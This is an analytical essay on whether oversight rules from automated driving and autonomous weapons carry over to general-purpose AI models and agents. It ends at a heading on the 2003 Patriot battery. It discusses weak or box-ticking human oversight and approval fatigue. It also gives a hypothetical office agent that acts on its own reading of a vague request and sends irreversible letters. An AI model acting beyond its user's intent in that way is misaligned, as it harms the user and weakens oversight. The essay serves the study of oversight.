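# Do oversight requirements transfer from driving and weapons to general-purpose AI models?

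## What oversight means and when a requirement transfers

Human oversight of an AI system is human activity meant to reduce the risks of using it. People monitor what the system does, judge whether something is going wrong, intervene, or review the results afterwards. The oversight rules for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons concern machines that do a known job. Lawmakers now ask for human oversight of AI more broadly, including products built on models with no single job, such as chat assistants and coding tools. Whether the older requirements help with these products depends on what made them work for cars and weapons.

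*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prescribes how a car with a motorway pilot, which regulators call an automated lane keeping system, hands control back to its driver. If the car is steering and braking by itself at 110 km/h and its sensors detect roadworks ahead, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill. Few such cars may be on sale in the near future, because Mercedes and BMW are leaving this class of automation for now, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German motor trade publication Autohaus. The regulation is still a fully worked example of how a machine hands a job back to a person.

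Suppose an assistant on an office computer has access to email, shared files and a payment account, and its user types "sort out my supplier contracts". The user may want the contracts filed in order, the expensive ones renegotiated, or the unused ones cancelled. The assistant acts on one of these readings, opens files, drafts letters and perhaps sends them. Nobody wrote down beforehand which situations it should hand back to the user. If it stops halfway, the user first has to find out what it has already done. It is also less obvious what would count as a standstill. If the assistant pauses after sending three of five cancellation letters, three suppliers have already been told that their contracts are over, while the other two contracts are still running.

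### Models, systems and agents

Part of the difference is in how developers build the software. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain that developers of task-specific systems start from a task. Developers collect inputs with the right answers, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid, and train the system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also be right about new applicants. To use the system for a different task, they usually have to rebuild it from scratch.

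A general-purpose model starts without a task of that kind. Developers train a language model, for example, by having it fill in missing words in a large body of text. The model forms an internal representation of language, which people can then use for jobs that nobody trained it to do. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines such a model, in the European Commission's quotation, as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies can build it into many different products. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can help to decide on loans, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. Each use has its own dangers, from discrimination in lending to security holes in software. They grant that their distinction between general-purpose and single-purpose systems is a simplification, since developers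 also train some single-purpose systems this way. But they still consider a general-purpose model to be general-purpose after someone has tuned it for one prediction task.

According to the European Commission, an AI model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Austrian regulator RTR calls the system general-purpose if it can still serve many purposes, as ChatGPT can. The distinction between model and system matters for oversight because a person watches and interrupts a system in use. The company that trained the underlying model may not know how others will adapt it or for what purpose.

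An agent, such as the office assistant, is a system built on a general-purpose model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or payment services. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an agent as carrying out a series of actions that no human has programmed one by one. A basic chatbot gives a single output in reply to a query. The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, but the European Commission holds that the Act's definitions of models and systems already cover them, so the same rules apply.

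### Oversight, control and the loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate risks "in the use of an AI system for a specific task". Its framework grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar in 2025 and responds in part to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Somebody has to assign the role of overseer. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Under this framework, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

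The words "for a specific task" are central to that definition. The framework places an "oversight layer" around a "task layer", and anyone who fills in its template begins by describing the task, its goals and its risks. The worked example is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist can audit such a tool because it is clear what a missed bleed is. Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, all of which are tasks that can be named in advance. They list general-purpose models and agents among the sources of new difficulty, and they accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact. Still, their definition requires a specific task, and it is an open question how far telling the office assistant to "sort out my supplier contracts" supplies one.

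Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, review the literature on management and on AI and argue for distinguishing "oversight" from "control", terms that regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. Control, in their account, acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight mostly detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A car's fuel injection works too fast for any person to follow, so engineers set its limits in advance, which is control with no human present. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it. This doesn't prevent the fraud, and is tolerable only because the payment can be undone.

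Two points in their argument matter when moving a rule from one field to another. First, control requires a person to judge in real time what is allowed, unless the limits are clearly and completely defined. Second, oversight meant to prevent harm requires control, because spotting a failure early is of little use to someone who cannot act on it.

The boundary between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager can describe either as a machine overseen by a person or as one system that includes a person. They also count live monitoring as "active oversight", although it happens in real time and often ends in an act of control. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for the whole range, including the override button. The term "human oversight" in a law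 is best read in this broad sense.

A person "in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect, as when the office assistant drafts a cancellation letter and waits for a click. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and may step in, like a pilot monitoring an aircraft's automatic flight guidance. The motorway driver fits neither description well and is closer to a reserve than to a supervisor. The UN regulation allows for the possibility that the driver is using an on-board screen for something else while the car drives, and it requires the screen to shut off when the takeover signal comes.

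Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, the person was meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, which also produced the demand for "meaningful human control", the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback for further training. With AI agents, the user has to do all three jobs while also trying to finish their own task.

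### The conditions behind a requirement

Manheim and Homewood give an example of how sound oversight can stop working when the use of a machine changes, even if the machine itself does not. A self-driving car relies on a passenger who can take over if heavy rain blinds the system or a sensor fails. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, there is no longer anyone who can take over. Similarly, the car's fallback might be to pull over and wait for instructions. That works while somebody is on board to notice, but it may not work once the car carries only parcels.

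A requirement transfers if the conditions that made it work in its first domain also hold in the new one. It is not enough for the wording to fit both domains. The six conditions below are an analytical test built for this comparison, and no regulation lists them in this form. They draw on the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues and Manheim and Homewood name, and on the structure of the driving rules. The driving examples all come from the UN regulation on lane keeping.

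1. A task fixed in advance. The motorway pilot keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h by controlling its steering and speed.

2. Operating limits that someone can state and the system can detect. The pilot may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the car leaves such a road, or the weather rules out operation, the system must normally begin to hand back at once. Engineers call a set of limits like this an operational design domain, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes writing them for AI systems in general.

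3. An overseer able to judge. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious movement of the head, from the last 30 seconds. The regulation can leave it there because the job that the car hands back is one that every licensed driver has already learned.

4. Time to act. After the takeover signal the driver has at least ten seconds before the car begins its own stopping manoeuvre. There is an exception for severe failures, when the car may begin at once.

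5. A safe state. The manoeuvre ends in a standstill, in the place that carries the least risk under the circumstances. The car does not move off again without manual input.

6. An identifiable responsible party. The manufacturer or its authorised representative applies for approval, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate to the testing body that the system complies. A recorder on board stores the exchanges between system and driver, which helps to establish afterwards which of them was driving.

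Not every requirement depends on all six conditions. A duty to keep records depends heavily on having someone answerable for them and hardly at all on a ten-second warning. One condition can also make up for another. The bank can do without time to act because it can reverse the payment, and a system with very tight limits needs less from the person watching it. Driving is moving in this direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, even though a driverless car has no alert driver to rely on. A missing condition is therefore a reason to look for a substitute before giving up on the requirement. Each requirement has to be tested separately, and the answer will often be a matter of degree.

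### Three possible outcomes

Sometimes a requirement transfers unchanged. For example, the rule that a car must stop safely when its driver fails to respond serves the same purpose in a delivery van with a driver at the wheel.

Sometimes a requirement transfers only after it is changed. If a van has no driver, stopping still lowers the risk of a collision, but nobody on board will notice that the van is standing at the roadside. The operator has to add something, perhaps an alarm in a control room and a person there with the authority to send help.

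A company can also meet the requirement on paper without reducing the risk. A ten-year-old in the driver's seat of the motorway car, with belt fastened and eyes open, might well satisfy the sensors that check for an available driver. The system would then have grounds to keep driving, and the recorder would show nothing unusual, although no one in the car could take over.

A requirement of this last sort is easy to mistake for one that works, because the paperwork looks the same. Manheim and Homewood argue that having a human in the loop does not by itself show that a system is meaningfully supervised. Some processes include a person only to tick a box and give that person's judgement no real effect. They want developers to justify, for each risk, why the chosen method is enough, explain how it could fail, and open that reasoning to outside review. A requirement can also shift blame without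 reducing the danger. Gaube and colleagues describe how badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do it.

With agents, this can result from what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The office assistant's log might show forty approvals for forty actions, each with a time and a name, but not whether the user had read any of the letters. To find out, someone would have to mix a few wrong letters in with the right ones and count how many the user stopped.

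## Driving: limited operating conditions and a planned fallback

Researchers have measured drivers this way for more than a decade. They put people in self-driving cars or simulators, hand control back to them, and time the response. After real crashes, investigators work out where the driver was looking in the last few seconds. Drivers do worse in these studies than early designers hoped, and the newest driving rules rely on them less.

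### The SAE scheme

Most rules on automated driving take their terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which engineers call J3016. SAE is a standards body for vehicle engineers, and its document classifies automation features but sets no safety requirements. The definitions here come from the April 2021 edition. A UN working group has an item called "SAE J3016-2026" on its agenda for December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

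The scheme starts from the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. This includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising what is on it, deciding how to respond, planning manoeuvres and signalling. J3016 excludes choosing the destination and route. A person makes those choices, so the car does not need information about the purpose of the trip.

A driving feature's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. These can cover road type, speed, weather, time of day, geography, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. An ODD applies to a feature, not a whole car. A car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking, each with its own limits and automation level.

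Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its ODD. A person can take over the driving, or either the person or the system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 describes this as a stable, stopped condition, meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A fallback doesn't have to end in a stop, because a person who takes over will usually keep driving.

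The levels then follow from who does what:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
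| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1. If the car also steers, it is level 2, and the driver must still watch the road constantly. The driver's role changes substantially at level 3, where the system watches the road and the driver may look away. In the definition that Hogan Lovells' *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021) reproduces, a level 3 user must still respond to the system's requests and to failures elsewhere in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part. Level 4 does not require anyone to respond to such requests or failures.

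A level 3 or level 4 label indicates who is responsible for the fallback, but not how hard the driving is. A feature that moves an empty car around one parking garage at walking pace can be level 4, and so can a taxi service that covers a whole city in the rain. Without a stated operational design domain (ODD), "level 4" does not describe a capability that anyone could test. People who apply these levels to AI agents tend to omit the ODD.

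Level 5 has the same division of labour as level 4 and differs only in that its ODD is unlimited. J3016 takes "unlimited" to mean that the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could, so a level 5 car may stop if a blizzard or a flood would stop such a driver. Even this level is therefore measured against what people can do with the same vehicle on the same roads.

### A takeover at 130 km/h

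UN Regulation No. 157 sets speed limits for level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. The first version, from 2021, capped speed at 60 km/h and was meant for traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, but still only on divided roads.

The regulation distinguishes events known in advance from those the system detects on the way. Suppose the car is doing 130 km/h and its map shows that the central barrier ends some way ahead, which will take the car outside its ODD. The system has to request a takeover early enough that the car can still stop before the barrier ends if the driver never responds.

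The request starts with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, or 144 metres at 130 km/h, the system must make the warning more insistent. The car keeps driving normally in the meantime, although it may slow down. At a steady 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in the ten seconds that must pass before the stopping manoeuvre. The system is then meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At that rate the car needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. To be safe with a driver who has fallen asleep, the system therefore has to issue the request more than half a kilometre before the barrier ends.

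The system can't ask the driver in advance to take over for roadworks that are missing from the map or a load that has just fallen off a lorry, so it asks as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

The driver's job is much smaller than the term "human fallback" implies. The system has to deal with an imminent crash itself, and the driver gets ten seconds for an orderly takeover of a car that is still under control. If the driver does nothing, the designers planned for the car to come to a standstill, even on a motorway, where that may be unpleasant for the driver.

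These figures come from the 2023 text of Regulation 157, one of roughly ninety rules that the European Commission listed for possible amendment by the UN vehicle forum in June 2026. Any amendments the forum adopted then would not yet apply, because they must first go through a six-month objection period. China uses the same basic design. Its mandatory standard, which covers new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a level 3 car to reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

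### How well people take over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with automation of level 2 or higher. Takeover time in this research usually runs from the request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver first brakes or steers. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.7 seconds, well below ten seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

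That last finding is a reason to treat the 2.7 seconds with caution. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen within the hour, while a commuter may go for months without a request to take over. Many of the experiments also staged an emergency, which makes people respond faster, whereas most requests under Regulation 157 should be routine.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at about 113 km/h, sometimes while reading, and asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for that whole range rather than for the average driver. The ten-second minimum is clearly too short for the slowest drivers, because under the UN rule the car would already have begun to stop before they took over.

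Drivers can also respond promptly and still drive poorly. In an earlier simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after they took over. Regulation 157 covers the driver who doesn't respond at all, but it does much less about the driver who responds in three seconds and then wanders across the lane for the next half minute.

### How well people watch

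The record is worse for people whose job is to watch continuously. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

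The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but delayed its response for one second. Uber had built in that delay to prevent needless hard braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

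The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but much of its report is about Uber. Uber had designed its emergency response to rely on an alert operator. Such a person might well have saved Herzberg, who was in the system's view for more than five seconds. But the company had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and managers rarely reviewed the camera footage of operators to see whether they were paying attention. The board counted this weak supervision among the contributing factors, along with Uber's lack of adequate measures against what the board called automation complacency.

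Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, provides evidence from ordinary owners. The US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. Of the 956 crashes the agency reviewed, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Among crashes with enough data to reconstruct what the driver could see, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand in 59, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed did nothing or reacted too late.

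NHTSA attributed much of this to Autopilot's design. Autopilot monitored drivers mainly by sensing a slight turning force on the steering wheel, which drivers can apply by resting a hand on it while looking elsewhere. The agency judged this check too weak for such a permissive system, and saw a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could easily switch off some of the changes.

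Many drivers in these crashes had several seconds to act and did not use them, and more warning time would not have helped those who weren't looking. The crash numbers cannot show how often Autopilot drivers fail to watch the road, because they leave out the hazards that attentive drivers dealt with. They also cannot show whether the same people would have crashed more without the system.

Bocharov (2021), who chaired a UN task force on driver assistance, describes two ways level 2 supervision can fail. The system may perform so poorly that constant corrections interfere with driving, or so well that the driver stops supervising. Improving the system reduces the first problem but makes the second more likely, and it is hard to find a level of performance that avoids both.

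UN rules have nevertheless become more permissive at level 2. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets drivers disengage only with systems of level 3 and above, and states that level 2 systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". A later revision allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the car overtakes without being instructed to, provided that a camera detects that they are looking ahead. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that this invites the inattention that the research describes. A camera is a better check than a force sensor because it measures where the eyes are pointing, but it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

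### The 2026 regulations: from a watching driver to a safety argument

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task (level 3 and above). One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Their contents are largely parallel.

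Neither text binds every carmaker yet. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the approval version, Regulation No. 185, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation then becomes law unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties disagree. Countries that use the other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, must write it into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may decline to do so if it gives its reasons.

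Both texts cover two kinds of feature. One kind may hand the driving back to a "fallback user", as the motorway pilot does. The other never relies on a person as a fallback, even when people are in the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a clarification from SAE that the same standard applies to both, which must aim to stop in a safe location, and within the traffic rules, after leaving the ODD. The UN text calls the result a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than SAE's "minimal risk condition".

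The manufacturer has to describe an ODD for each feature. Under the draft guidance, the description lists attributes, their values and the links between them. For example, a car might be safe at 120 km/h on a dry road but only at 80 km/h in heavy rain, so the manufacturer has to state speed and weather together. Testers may try the car inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, according to the drafting papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Tests outside the ODD show whether the system detects that it has left. The same papers leave a common taxonomy for describing ODDs for later, so for now two manufacturers may describe the same road in different terms.

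The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the product's life. For this requirement, auditors examine the organisation rather than the car. The manufacturer must then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the feature is safe enough in its stated ODD. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. If people are part of the fallback, the guidance says that test subjects should resemble the expected users and should not all be engineers.

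According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring after the sale, promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences, follow up on serious events within a short period, and report periodically on broader trends. A recorder stores when the system was switched on and off, as under Regulation 157. Regulators would also like to catch problems before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission tested some possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

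Under Regulation 157, a regulator can check much of what matters with a stopwatch and a test track, such as whether the warning escalates within four seconds and whether the car waits for ten. The new texts depend more on the management system, the safety case and the monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group put it in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). When a car has no fallback user, the safety argument no longer includes a watching driver and depends instead on the judgement of the engineers who write the safety case and the officials who decide whether to accept it.

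This is reasonable because a fixed set of track tests cannot cover a taxi in a city centre, a motorway lorry and a campus shuttle, and a company that knows the tests can build for them. But it makes the standard harder to define precisely. The texts require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 has guidance that quantifies this driver's performance in some situations. When a car cuts in, for example, the driver notices after 0.4 seconds and starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. Under the new rules, manufacturers explain how they apply the idea, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that any one approach is better than another. Two companies could therefore measure different things and both conclude that they had met the standard.

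Consumer Reports supports the safety case but wants somebody independent to check it. In the United States, where no authority approves a car before sale, it fears that the safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It also asks for the number of miles driven with the system on, because a crash count means little without it. These objections are weaker in countries with type approval, where an authority reviews the case before sale. The authority still needs people who can find the weak point in an argument that a much larger company has spent years preparing. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment.

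The draft also still includes a fallback user, and its drafters disagree about how to tell whether that person is ready to take over. Under the current text, looking at the area relevant to driving counts as evidence of readiness. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed that the user must also be physically able to reach the controls and must have shown an appropriate response. They want the system to hand over control gradually and take it back if the person is driving unsafely, which would begin to address the problem that Merat and colleagues found.

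### Where driving meets the six conditions, and where it doesn't

Driving almost perfectly meets the first condition, that the task is fixed in advance. The dynamic driving task is the same on every trip, and the law and the driving test described it long before anyone automated it.

A manufacturer can state a car's operating limits, and a level 3 car must detect when it is about to cross them. But stating a limit doesn't ensure that the car stays within it. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, and the owner's manual stated this limit, but the software let the driver use it there anyway. The National Transportation Safety Board listed Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to suitable conditions among the causes.

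At level 3, the person has time to act because the system is designed to keep driving while they get ready to take over. A level 2 driver has only as much time as the hazard allows, which may be one second.

The safe state is the condition that people in other fields envy most, but it can fail even in driving. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which its designers had intended as the safe response to a collision, and dragged her about six metres. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A stop is safe only if the system has correctly identified the situation. The UN drafters have yet to settle what a manufacturer owes after a car has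 reached its mitigated risk condition, and how a car should behave if the remote helper it expects does not respond.

In driving, someone is always answerable, but jurisdictions differ on who. In a report published by the Scottish Law Commission, the law commissions of England and Scotland proposed separate legal roles for the company behind the system, the "user-in-charge" in the vehicle, and the operator of a vehicle that has no such user. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* explains that Texas treats the automated system as the operator when it is switched on, but generally sends the traffic ticket to the owner or the company that holds the permit. Because a machine can't pay a fine, a person or company has to be held responsible, and at least in driving there are only a few candidates.

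A driver overseeing an automated car can still judge its driving, but has trouble paying sustained attention to a machine that is nearly always right. The operator in Tempe and the Autopilot owners all knew how to brake. Cameras and alarms can raise attention somewhat, but the more reliable remedy in the rules so far has been to build a car that stops safely when nobody responds. Regulators could require this because they knew which task the car was doing, where it was doing it, and what stopping meant.

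## Weapons: human judgement over the use of force

A driver can take back the wheel while the car is moving, but the officer responsible for an autonomous weapon may make the last human decision an hour before it fires, without knowing exactly what it will hit. Since 2014 governments have discussed at the United Nations what that officer has to know and decide. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of these weapons, but they still have no treaty, and the two best-known standards for human involvement have different requirements.

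### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the group's description of these weapons in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That description covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

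People are still involved earlier on, when somebody decides to use the weapon and sets what it will search for. Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. Article 36 (2024), a British disarmament organisation, calls those parameters a "target profile". The user gives the weapon a general description, such as the signal of a certain kind of radar, but doesn't choose, and may not know, which object will match it or precisely when and where.

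Sari considers the new description broad in two ways. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technology to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text only requires them to operate together. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a distant launcher fire, and these parts may change from one attack to the next. The description also depends on what a combination is capable of, so read literally, it could cover a sensor that might one day contribute to an autonomous attack. Software that only helps staff to plan, such as a language model, presumably stays outside the description until someone connects it to a weapon.

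### Limits on target, place, time and scale

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to circle over ten kilometres of coast for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar that switches on. Nobody has chosen a particular radar, so the commander has to judge in advance what else might give off the same signal and who might be nearby.

The December 2025 draft would have states limit the scale of such an operation by type of target, duration, geographical area and number of attacks. All four limits help keep the commander's forecast accurate. A time limit matters because information goes out of date: a mobile radar that stood in an empty field at noon may be next to a clinic by two o'clock. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the software misidentifies targets. The draft would also have states ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person,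 for instance by learning during the flight. People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

These limits resemble a car's operational design domain. But a manufacturer describes that domain once for each driving feature, while a commander must reset the limits for each operation, with whatever information is available that day.

They are based on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. The draft therefore prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires.

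The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop this law, wants two further rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, whereas a tank remains one until it is destroyed or captured. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not carry a significant risk of killing such soldiers, or civilians. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

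The ICRC would allow attacks on objects only if they are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its example of an object that fails this test is a civilian bus that soldiers use for a day, which may be a lawful target while it carries them but may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. The drone over the coast would pass the test if the signal reliably identified military radars.

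Neither rule was in the group's draft of July 2026. An earlier version had included the restriction on objects, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) repeated the call for a ban on weapons that target people. Russia opposes any additional restriction of this kind. Its delegate argued in September that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could do less harm, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A weapon that strikes more precisely than a frightened soldier may do less harm, but that doesn't address the ICRC's point that the weapon would have to recognise when a person had surrendered.

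### Two standards for human involvement

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy. Its co-founder Richard Moyes explained the reasoning behind it in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), starting from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, doesn't have substantial control. Control therefore requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the ability to intervene, and accountability.

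The US Department of Defense uses another phrase in *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive dates from 2012, and the requirements described here come from the January 2023 revision. The table sorts both standards by who would have to meet them, though Article 36 did not divide its own elements this way.

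| | Meaningful human control | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Knows the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings well enough to judge this particular attack, and answers for it | Authorises use with appropriate care, under the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Operator | Understands what the weapon is doing and can intervene in time | Has training, an understandable display of the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off |
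| Testers | Show that the weapon is predictable and reliable, and that users can understand it | Verify hardware and software, test under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes |

The directive is the more specific of the two about testing. Testers must show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

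The directive is looser about what a person must do in a given attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It also distinguished judgement over the use of force from control over the weapon. An officer who decides how, when, where and why to launch the drone over the coast has exercised judgement, even if the drone then flies without a radio link. Under Article 36's standard, a drone that nobody can call back is much harder to justify. The drone's supporters would have to argue that the commander's information would stay accurate for the whole two hours.

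The standards also differ in how binding they are. The American military must follow the directive, although the department that issued it can rewrite it. Article 36's phrase is binding only if governments adopt it.

### Tracking and tracing

Neither standard explains why a person who isn't touching the weapon should count as controlling it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and responsibility, under which people control an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from one person's mind to systems of people and machines, and derived two conditions for control.

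The first is tracking, which means that the arrangement has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a nearby clinic gives a commander reason to spare a radar, the weapon must behave differently when the clinic is there. The weapon doesn't have to understand the reason, and an accurate map that marks the clinic as a no-fire zone would be enough.

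The second is tracing. For any outcome, at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use must have been able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to recognize that others may justly hold them responsible. Formally naming someone as responsible is not enough if they had no way to understand the software.

On this account, a live operator is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. Designers and commanders can exercise control without being present when the weapon fires. An operator who approves every shot may still lack control if the arrangement responds to the wrong things or if nobody involved understands it.

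### The Patriot battery in 2003

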